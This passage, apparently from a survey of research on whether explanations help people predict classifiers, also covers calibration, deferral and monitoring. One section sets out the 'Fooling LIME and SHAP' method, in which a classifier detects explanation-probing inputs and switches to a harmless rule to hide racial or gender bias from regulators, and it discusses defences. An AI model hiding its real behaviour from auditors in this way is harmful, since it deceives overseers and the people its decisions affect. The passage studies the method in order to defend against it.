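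Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on images. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their three main analyses cover 723 participants, about 30 for each combination of explanation and task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five training images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new test images. Most groups saw heatmaps on the training images but not on the test images. Participants could look back at the training images so that they had less to remember.

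The researchers chose tasks that differ in what a person would have to discover:

- **Wolves and huskies.** As in the earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the classifier relied on the background.
- **Leaves.** The two plant families are hard for non-experts to tell apart by shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins and edges.
- **Foxes.** A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the photographs were ones it had got wrong.

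The table shows the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time and measures how much the score drops.

| Explanation during training | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
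| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| GradCAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people predict the wolf classifier. GradCAM's gain of 20 points is among the largest in this literature. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients clearly helped with the leaves, and nothing helped with the foxes. The best method therefore depends on the task. GradCAM's coarse blobs may work well for showing that a network uses the background, while the gradient's finer maps may be better for leaf veins.

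Colin and colleagues think the fox task shows a general limit of heatmaps. A heatmap marks where the important pixels are but doesn't identify what about them matters. If it highlights snow behind a husky, people can see at once what the classifier is responding to. But both fox species have ears, so if it highlights those, the classifier might be responding to their size, shape or colour. The researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two categories in each task. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions looked very alike with every heatmap method. There were only three tasks, though, so some other difference between the fox task and the other two could be responsible.

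Earlier image studies had also been discouraging. In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, heatmaps did not help people predict the system's answers, even though people could see the heatmaps while predicting. Colin and colleagues describe another study in which participants saw four possible outputs for an image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. This is a useful test of whether explanations help people spot errors, but it doesn't require them to predict any output.

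### Changing an output is easier than predicting it

The participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* had more practice than those in either of these experiments. The classifiers in the study sorted hotel reviews into fake and genuine. People are only about 60 percent accurate at this task, so their own opinions about the reviews would be of little use. One classifier was linear and was right 88 percent of the time. The other used BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and was right 90 percent of the time.

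The researchers paid 173 people to spend 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Participants guessed the classifier's output for each review, then edited the text to make the classifier less confident or, if possible, change its output. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", but could not turn a good stay into a bad one. During training, coloured highlights marked the words that mattered most, and the highlights and output updated after each edit. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the outputs for about 225 texts.

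| Classifier | Explanation during training | Outputs predicted | Test outputs changed by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Weights of a linear copy | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT | Linear copy and lists of cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

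No explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the classifier's outputs. After an hour and a half, participants did about as well as someone who ignored the classifier and judged, with 60 percent accuracy, whether each review was fake. Such a person would match about 58 percent of the classifier's outputs if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's.

The researchers trained the linear copy to imitate BERT on another 13,700 hotel reviews, and it gave the same output as BERT on 88 percent of them. Anyone who could apply all its weights would therefore have predicted BERT very well. People who had seen those weights highlighted in 20 reviews predicted about 60 percent of the outputs correctly. The explanation contained most of the information they needed, but they couldn't collect all the weights, remember them and add them up.

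Changing an output takes much less knowledge than predicting it, because a person can delete a few words that push the score towards "fake" without working out the total. One group saw highlights and lists of the 20 words with the largest weights for each category. After both were removed, this group changed 31.6 percent of BERT's outputs, compared with 12.4 percent for the group that never had explanations. About one edit in five used a word from the lists. The linear copy's weights without the lists also seemed to help, but that result was borderline.

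For the linear classifier, much of the benefit disappeared once the explanations were removed. People who could see its weights during training changed 36.7 percent of outputs, compared with 8.2 percent for people who couldn't. On the test reviews, when nobody could see the weights, the two groups did almost equally well.

### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

Developers usually compare explanation methods with automatic measures of faithfulness, such as how far the classifier's score falls when they delete the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important. Colin and colleagues found that the methods that did well on this measure weren't the ones that helped people most. Some of the methods that helped least with the wolves and leaves were among the most faithful, and a lack of faithfulness didn't explain why the methods failed with the foxes.

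But those methods also differed in other ways, such as how cluttered their maps looked. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only correctness. They showed 200 people lines that wandered up and down, each with a peak or a dip hidden somewhere along it. A simulated classifier put a line in class A if it had the peak and in class B if it had the dip. Because the lines wandered by similar amounts everywhere, people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The researchers made some heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlight sideways, so that it covered only part of the peak or dip.

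| Share of the highlight in the right place | Outputs predicted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness therefore matters, but its effect isn't proportional. Lowering it from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference, because people were already close to guessing at 70 percent. The experiment was too small to show whether a drop from 100 to 85 percent does any harm, and real explanation methods may well differ by about that much. It also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a badly placed highlight is worse than none.

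The rule fits in one sentence, and participants given perfect heatmaps could see a fully correct explanation while they predicted. Yet only 23 of the 51 got at least 80 percent right, and many of the rest stayed close to 50. The average of 69 percent mostly reflects a mix of people who had worked out the rule and people who had not. Of the 14 who could state the rule afterwards, 12 were in the successful group. Another 9 people in that group described a wrong rule, so they may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to say what they had learned.

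A heatmap can draw attention away from a simple pattern. In Im and colleagues' experiment with blurred photographs, if the classifier detected no bus or train in the original, it never detected one in the blurred version. Asked to describe the model, 83 percent of participants without explanations mentioned this pattern, compared with only 12.5 percent of those shown SmoothGrad or GradCAM heatmaps. Some of the others offered elaborate theories, such as that the classifier struggled with vehicles seen at certain angles. The groups were very small, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is large.

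### Conversations and chosen examples

If people fail because they misread explanations, a chat assistant that answers their questions might help. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions. An additive model predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, and graphs showed the effect of each feature, such as temperature or wind speed. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so some of its curves made no sense, such as one that predicted more rentals in high winds.

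Half the participants could question an assistant built on a language model, which could also run the bicycle model. The others had a fixed list of questions and answers. After 16 practice cases and a further round of predictions, everyone answered multiple-choice questions without help:

| Measure | Chat assistant | Fixed answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% |
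| Where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Participants made little use of the help, and with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group without graphs or help, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. Both groups predicted the true number of rentals better than the model did, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with 121. They may have used common sense about cycling in the wind, which doesn't require knowing what the model would predict.

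Another approach is to choose better examples. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, present a method for picking a few stretches of data to represent a forecasting model's behaviour. It favours important events, such as sudden jumps, and avoids choosing several that look alike. In their experiment, 103 people, mostly science and engineering students, looked at six examples of a model's forecasts of share prices. They then saw new price charts, each with three possible forecasts, and had to pick the one from the same model.

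People who saw examples chosen by INSIGHTS were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who saw examples chosen by an older method and 33 percent for guessing. The difference between the methods could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and there was no comparison group without examples. Still, both groups did well after only a few minutes, probably because the model was simple. It repeated the previous price with some random noise added, so someone who noticed that its forecasts lagged one step behind the real prices knew almost everything about it.

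Neither experiment used a classifier, so, as with the apartment prices, the results may not carry over to predicting categories.

### Would experts or longer training help?

Most participants in these experiments were students or people working for small payments online. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for a five-to-eight-minute session. Someone who worked with a classifier every day would have more reason to study its explanations and more time to learn from them.

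The evidence on experts is limited and not encouraging. Im and colleagues recruited people with machine-learning experience and found that no heatmap significantly improved their predictions, including an "oracle" heatmap that the researchers drew using hand-made rules so that its pattern would reveal most of the answers. People were right 68 percent of the time with the oracle heatmap and 57 percent without explanations, but the margins of error were about 11 points on each side.

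*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which professional fraud analysts judged whether online purchases, each with 112 features, were fraudulent. Some saw only the purchase and a model's estimate of the probability of fraud, while others also saw the six features that had contributed most to the estimate. With the estimate alone, the analysts' mistakes cost 9.2 percent of the possible revenue. With explanations from three methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, the losses were between 9.7 and 11.6 percent, which was not a significant difference. Because the analysts could see the model's estimate, the experiment didn't test whether explanations helped them predict it.

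More training doesn't reliably help either. The hotel-review participants had 90 minutes, a bonus for each correct guess and a classifier they could experiment with, but they still predicted about as well as someone who had never seen the classifier. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the group with perfect heatmaps did better than chance after seven practice cases. People who grasp a simple rule seem to do so quickly. But none of these experiments lasted weeks, so they can't show what a loan officer would learn from a thousand explained decisions.

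Long experiments with experts are expensive, and Poché and colleagues note that even ordinary human studies are hard to scale up. Larger studies would be especially valuable for text and tables, where the best-known results come from Hase and Bansal's study of 32 students.

### When do explanations help?

Explanations most clearly helped people predict outputs when one cue, or a few, determined most of them. The wolf classifier relied on the background, and the simulated classifier in Baer and colleagues' experiment relied on a single peak or dip. The apartment experiments fit this pattern, since people predicted the model well when they saw two weights but not when they saw eight. With fake hotel reviews, many small effects determine the output, and knowing the largest ones is not enough to predict it.

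People also have to be able to recognise the cue in a new case. Snow is easy to recognise once someone has noticed that it matters. But whatever the network uses to tell a kit fox from a red fox may have no name, and the heatmap doesn't provide one.

Tables have a further advantage over text. Every person in the income data has an age, an education and a number of working hours, so 16 explained examples give people 16 chances to learn how each one affects the output. Sixteen film reviews may share few important words, and the next review will probably contain none of the words the explanations covered. This would explain why LIME did better on incomes, although Hase and Bansal's data are too limited to confirm it.

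Prototypes helped only when people could look at them while predicting the output for an edited version of the same input. People then only have to judge whether a particular edit matters, without remembering the explanation or working out whether it applies to an unrelated case. For the same reason, an explanation is more likely to help an applicant who wants to know what would happen if they paid off one debt than a clerk who wants to predict the decisions on tomorrow's applications.

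In almost all of these experiments, participants saw only local explanations. Nobody told the people looking at wolves that the classifier relied on the background, although this would probably have helped them more than any heatmap. The lists of cue words for BERT came closest to telling people such a rule, and they helped people most in changing its outputs. A developer who has found a simple rule could state it and use local explanations as examples. If there is no simple rule, as with the foxes, more heatmaps are unlikely to make up for the lack of one.

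## Why do people feel they can predict a classifier when they cannot?

Developers often judge explanations by asking users whether the explanations helped. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, such ratings did not predict whether students would get the classifier's outputs right. But the ratings may not have measured whether students felt able to predict the next output, since an explanation can seem good without giving anyone that feeling. Schuff and colleagues therefore asked people directly how predictable a classifier seemed, and compared their answers with how well they predicted it.

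They wrote 60 candidate statements and narrowed them to six with the help of experts, interviews and a trial with 200 people. Users rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and their average rating is their score.

| Topic | The two statements, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Overall predictability | The system is predictable. I can tell how it will probably respond. |
| Experience | I have seen enough responses to predict it. Past responses tell me what to expect. |
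| Regularity | It follows a consistent pattern. I can tell why it decides as it does. |

Experience and regularity are separate topics because a system can be hard to predict either when people have little experience with it or when it behaves irregularly. Someone who has rolled a die a thousand times still can't predict the next roll. But people answered the three pairs of statements so similarly that a single average of their answers is enough.

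In the trial, an invented classifier sorted coloured shapes into A and B. People who saw many consistent examples rated its predictability about two points higher than people who saw very inconsistent ones. So people's sense of how predictable a classifier is can match how predictable it actually is, at least when they have no prior opinions about the task.

### An experiment with restaurant reviews

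Another 200 people used a classifier that labelled short restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It gave each word a score and output "positive" if the scores added up to more than zero. It handled negation badly, labelling "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of eight groups. Six groups used the ordinary classifier. Two of these saw no explanations, two saw heatmaps over the words and two saw bar charts, and one group in each pair also had a box for trying out their own sentences. The heatmaps and bar charts showed the same numbers, which measured how much each word mattered but not in which direction. The other two groups saw no explanations and used a classifier that added random noise to every word's score.

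Everyone studied 20 examples, predicted the outputs for 20 new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire. The classifier misclassified half of the new sentences, so people who relied on their own reading of each one would score 50 percent.

| Difference between groups | Feeling of predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps instead of bar charts | higher | no clear difference |
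| Noise instead of no noise | no clear difference | lower |

The average rating was 5.39, so most people felt fairly sure of themselves. Heatmaps raised the rating by about 0.3 points compared with bar charts. Noise lowered the share of correct predictions by roughly 15 percentage points, though some loss was unavoidable because nobody can predict random noise. But people with the noisy classifiers felt just as able to predict them, even though the researchers had repeated two example sentences so that inconsistent outputs would stand out.

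Noise had a large effect on accuracy, and the effect is also visible in the raw scores. The effect of heatmaps is less certain. The researchers assigned the formats, but their analysis also adjusted for people's ratings of trust and of how well they understood the system, and the formats may have changed those ratings. Heatmaps also had no advantage among people who used the box to try out sentences. About a fifth of those who had the box didn't use it, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. The experiment also doesn't show whether heatmaps made people overconfident or bar charts made them too cautious.

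The results on trust and confidence are only correlations, because nobody assigned people a level of either. The simple correlation between feeling able to predict the classifier and predicting it correctly was only 0.05. After adjustment for trust and other factors, people who felt more able predicted somewhat better, while people who trusted the classifier more predicted worse. People who trusted the classifier may have expected it to give the right answer, and so mispredicted it on the sentences it got wrong. Alternatively, the people who studied the examples most carefully may have noticed more errors, and so trusted the classifier less and predicted it better.

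### The illusion of explanatory depth

Schuff and colleagues suspect that people feel they can predict a classifier because of the illusion of explanatory depth, a well-known bias that makes people overestimate how well they understand things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the bias, asked people in 2002 how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated their understanding of 48 items, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

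One possible cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. For example, someone who can use a can opener may feel that they know how it works.

Restaurant reviews offer an easy substitute of this kind. A reader who is asked what the classifier will output for "Wouldn't recommend" sees at once that the review is negative, and may not notice that this answers a different question. The classifier outputs "positive". The prediction feels safe because the reader judges the review quickly and confidently, and adding noise to the classifier does not weaken that judgement. People have no opinion of their own about coloured shapes, so they must rely on what they have seen. This would explain why ratings followed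 predictability in the first study but not in the second. However, the two studies differed in other ways, and a direct test would have to vary how familiar the task is within one experiment.

### Does the illusion appear with SHAP values?

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure for SHAP values. Participants played private lenders. A random forest of 100 decision trees estimated each applicant's risk of default from seven features, and a table showed 16 applicants at a time. The table colored values red if they raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it. Participants could bring up other applicants or invent their own.

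Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
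| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall into, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest estimate. Guessing would get 1.86 right on average. After exploring the explanations, people with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and people online averaged 2.66, about one more than they would have got by guessing.

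People became less confident when they saw their test results, but not when they took the test. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only for people with a moderator, who also spent longer writing. Asking users to explain the model to themselves may therefore not cure the illusion, because people working alone may not try hard enough to discover what they don't know.

The SHAP values were probably not the main source of the overconfidence. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any, and the later rise of 0.42 may partly reflect the extra time they spent with the model. A disappointing test result would also lower almost anyone's rating. Because everyone saw SHAP values before the test, the results can't show whether the values improved predictions.

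Rozenblit and Keil's account of the illusion fits this task well. People mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how they work together. The table named all seven features and showed their effects in colour, but it didn't show how the forest combined them. People also overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. Some participants remembered, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but overlooked that another feature, such as gender, had also mattered. Most people also have little practice explaining complex systems, and it is hard to know when an explanation is complete.

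An explanation can also seem clear because of what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easiest to understand when they grasped the stated information well but misjudged what was left unspecified. They found a full description of the model's architecture hard to understand, yet not detailed enough. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes complementary explanations to reduce such misreadings, and warns that letting people explore a model interactively doesn't guarantee understanding. Conversely, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes one in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their understanding but didn't significantly increase their sense of understanding it.

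### Classifiers that hide their own rule

So far, nobody has meant to mislead anyone. But a company might want regulators to misunderstand its classifier. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how it could use the altered inputs on which both methods depend. Many of these inputs look unlike any real person, so a classifier can detect them and switch to a harmless rule:

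1. Start with real records and make altered copies of them, as LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the real records from the copies.
3. Build a combined classifier that applies the biased rule to inputs that look real and the harmless rule to the rest.

In symbols, if $f$ is the biased rule and $\psi$ the harmless one, the combined classifier is

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

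Slack and colleagues made the biased rule as extreme as possible. For the COMPAS data on defendants, it output "high risk" for every African American and "low risk" for everyone else. The harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race. On data about loans in Germany, the biased rule used only gender, and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the disguise removed race or gender from first place in the explanation:

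| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates of communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The version built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on every real record in the test. The version built to fool SHAP matched it on 75 to 91 percent. Anyone who believed LIME's explanations for the defendants would think they knew the rule and predict the outputs from the irrelevant feature. They would be right about half the time, because about half the defendants were African American.

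The disguise fails if the second classifier can't distinguish altered copies from real records, and race then returns to the top of the explanations. One defence is to make the copies more realistic. Conditional SHAP values apply the same idea by avoiding impossible applicants. Changing LIME's settings did not help, but disguises built against LIME did not work against SHAP, so it is worth using both. *SHLIME* (2025) presents a more recent defence against the attack.

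A regulator with records of the classifier's real decisions has a simpler defence, which is to count those decisions by race. The classifier has to apply its biased rule to real people to have any effect, so the count would show that it rated every African American defendant high risk and nobody else. Subtler biases would be harder to spot this way, but the disguise would not hide them.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

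People can be misled about a classifier without anyone tampering with it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) wrote a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then searched for a set of if-then rules that would imitate it. The search excluded race and gender from the rules. It favoured rules that agreed with the classifier's outputs and used features people expect to matter, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

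Such rules can agree closely with the classifier because other features correlate with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a misleading explanation can match a classifier on every input in the data. They then asked experts in law and criminal justice whether they would trust the classifier. Experts who saw the misleading rules were 9.8 times as likely to trust it as those who saw its real rules.

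Unlike the explanations in Slack and colleagues' attack, these rules could help people predict ordinary outputs. A lawyer who used them might well predict the output for the next defendant correctly, but would be wrong about what happens if only the defendant's race changes. The lawyer could also be wrong about many defendants in a city where the features in the rules are less closely tied to race. A high score in forward simulation is therefore weak evidence that people know why a classifier produces its outputs. Counterfactual simulation is a better test if it includes changes to the features that the explanation leaves out.

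### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most people who use a classifier at work see its output before they decide anything, and what they need to know is when to follow it. If a classifier is right with probability $a$, and a person follows it in a share $f$ of the cases where it is right and overrules it in a share $o$ of the cases where it is wrong, then for a choice between two answers

$$\text{accuracy of decisions} = a f + (1-a)\,o$$

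Suppose the classifier is right 84 percent of the time, and someone follows 90 percent of its correct outputs and overrules 30 percent of its wrong ones. They will be right in about 80 percent of cases, which is worse than always following the classifier. Predicting its outputs would not change this result unless it also helped the person recognise the wrong ones.

Experiments suggest that explanations add little on average. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made hardly any difference, though the effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias. A later meta-analysis with 4,589 participants (Haag, 2026) compared decisions supported by explained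 AI with unaided decisions. This measures the combined benefit of the advice and the explanation, so it can't show what the explanation adds.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested the effect of a classifier's prediction separately from the effect of an anchor. They asked 300 people to judge either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw the classifier's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor. For incomes, where the classifier was right about 84 percent of the time, the prediction improved people's decisions, but adding the anchor made no significant difference. For reoffending, where it was right about 69 percent of the time, neither helped significantly.

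Even when the average effect is small, the benefit can be large in particular jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts on a manufacturing task had a median error rate five times lower with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. Heatmaps may be especially useful there because an expert can check the marked spot without knowing how the model will treat the next item.

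When people can't check the evidence themselves, a convincing explanation can make them accept a wrong answer. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whether a model had answered questions about pictures correctly, without showing them the pictures. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, and its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it. The researchers scored each explanation on how many of its details another model could confirm in the picture and how well it ruled out other answers. Seeing the scores raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and made them 15.4 points less likely to believe a wrong answer.

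## Can monitoring tell people what to expect from a classifier?

Monitoring records what a classifier does in use, without giving reasons for its outputs as explanations try to do. People can learn from these records which outputs are usual, when a particular output may be wrong, and when the classifier or its inputs have changed. The invented lender might learn from its records that its classifier rejects 60 percent of self-employed applicants, that it is wrong about a third of the time when its confidence is low, and that twice as many students applied this month as last month. A loan officer could use all of this without knowing how the classifier weighs its inputs.

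Knowing where a classifier errs can also be enough to predict its output when there are only two categories, because a wrong output must be the other category. If the categories are "husky" and "wolf", a dog breeder who recognises a husky in a snowy photo, and knows from the records that the classifier gets huskies in snow wrong, will correctly predict "wolf". With ten categories, the same knowledge would only rule out "husky".

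### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers can attach a confidence to each output, a number that is supposed to be the probability that the output is correct. A classifier is well calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort a classifier's outputs into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence, and average the gaps:

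$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of outputs and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, so fuller bins count for more. Suppose the lender checks ten outputs against what the applicants later did:

| Bin | Confidence of each output | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 (wrong), 0.94, 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
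| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 (wrong) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.57, 0.53 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The bins hold five, three and two outputs, so the error is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.115. The classifier's confidence is 11.5 percentage points too high on average. But ten outputs are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the output with a confidence of 0.96 had been right, the error would have been 0.055.

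A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful for spotting mistakes. If a classifier is right 70 percent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every output, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can tell from the confidence which outputs are wrong.

Developers can correct a classifier's confidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. If one category's score is 3 points above the other's, a standard formula gives a confidence of 0.95. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 0.82. Developers choose the number that works best on examples they kept out of training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, because the same category still has the highest score.

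In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite in newer image classifiers, which were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2 percent accurate and had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016.

But the correction can make calibration worse when the inputs change. Hekler and colleagues tested the classifiers on photographs with blur, noise and other damage. Damage usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a classifier that starts out underconfident can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident. Correcting its confidence removes that margin. For a network called EVA, every correction method they tried gave worse calibration than no correction at the two most severe levels of damage.

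*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image classifiers, similarly reports that temperature scaling fitted to clear images did not help with cloudy ones, where the calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), classifiers trained on photographs had calibration errors above 0.55 on sketches. The paper's own method often reduced the error to below 0.15, which still leaves confidence off by many percentage points. Confidence is therefore least dependable on unusual inputs, when people most need a warning.

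### Handing uncertain cases to a person

An organisation can let the classifier decide only when its confidence is above a threshold and defer the other cases to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that passes control to doctors when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides. The table applies several thresholds to the lender's ten outputs, and its last column assumes a loan officer gets 90 percent of the deferred cases right.

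| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Share of the classifier's decisions that are wrong | Expected mistakes in all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | 80% | 25% | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.97 | 20% | 0% | 0.8 |

Raising the threshold reduces mistakes but gives the loan officer more cases to decide. The officer working alone would make one mistake in ten cases, and the classifier and officer together make fewer than that only when the classifier decides just two cases. Only the highest threshold sends the officer the case that the classifier gets wrong with a confidence of 0.96, so deferral offers little protection against confident errors.

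The assumption about the loan officer may be too optimistic, because cases that are hard for the classifier may be hard for people too. Some methods, called learning to defer, therefore train a second model to assign each case to the classifier or the person, whichever is more likely to be right. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) points out that legal and accountability rules may forbid a machine from making the final decision in high-stakes cases. The person then decides every case and has to judge when to rely on the classifier.

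A classifier produces its confidence score at the same time as its output, so the score can't help anyone predict that output beforehand. Past records can help people make that prediction. If the classifier has always approved applicants with long credit histories, with confidence above 0.95, a loan officer can expect it to approve the next such applicant.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that sorts animals into wolves and huskies will put a photograph of a teapot into one of those categories too, perhaps with high confidence. A detector of unfamiliar inputs, also called an out-of-distribution detector, tries to flag the teapot:

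1. Give each input a score for how unlike the training examples it is. The score might be based on low confidence, or on how far the network's internal values are from those of typical training examples.
2. Choose a cut-off that accepts most familiar inputs, usually 95 percent of them.
3. Flag every input beyond the cut-off.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) explains that the standard measure of failure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar at this cut-off. This share depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes near inputs, which resemble the training categories but belong to new ones, from far inputs, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

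Current detectors still miss many unfamiliar images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on a difficult new set of images, and even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64.4 percent of the unfamiliar ones. One classifier let through an average of 21.2 percent on older test sets but 65.0 percent on the new one. Some of the older sets were flawed, and cleaning 11 of them lowered the average share let through from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. Detectors may therefore work better than people thought on easy cases and much worse on hard ones.

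Setting a detector to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more unfamiliar images. *ICONIC-444* (2026) set the cut-off to accept 99 percent of familiar images. Most detectors then also accepted more than 30 percent of the unfamiliar images, even in the categories that should have been easiest to spot.

False alarms are a problem because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A detector that matched the best result from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* would flag about 36 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar images. About one alarm in fifteen would be correct, and the detector would miss the other 64 unfamiliar images.

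A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The wolf classifier's training data included many huskies and many snowy scenes, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs might not flag a husky in snow, even though the classifier will call it a wolf.

### Has something changed?

A drift test is a check for gradual changes across many cases. To test the inputs, the lender picks a reference period, compares each feature's values with those from the latest month, and checks whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants were self-employed in the reference month and 260 of 1,000 are now. If the underlying share had not changed, a difference this large would occur only about once in 700 comparisons, so the lender can be fairly sure that its applicants have changed. Tests on outputs work the same way, for example by comparing the share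 of applicants the classifier rejects.

Testing many features produces false alarms. If the lender tests 50 features every month and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, it should expect two or three alarms a month even when nothing has changed. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

A real change may also be harmless. If more self-employed people apply and the classifier handles them well, its accuracy won't fall. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing methods for raising alarms about such changes and proposes a method based on disagreement between models. Under certain assumptions about how the data have changed, this method provably detects harmful changes and avoids most of these false alarms.

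#### Why accuracy needs fresh labels

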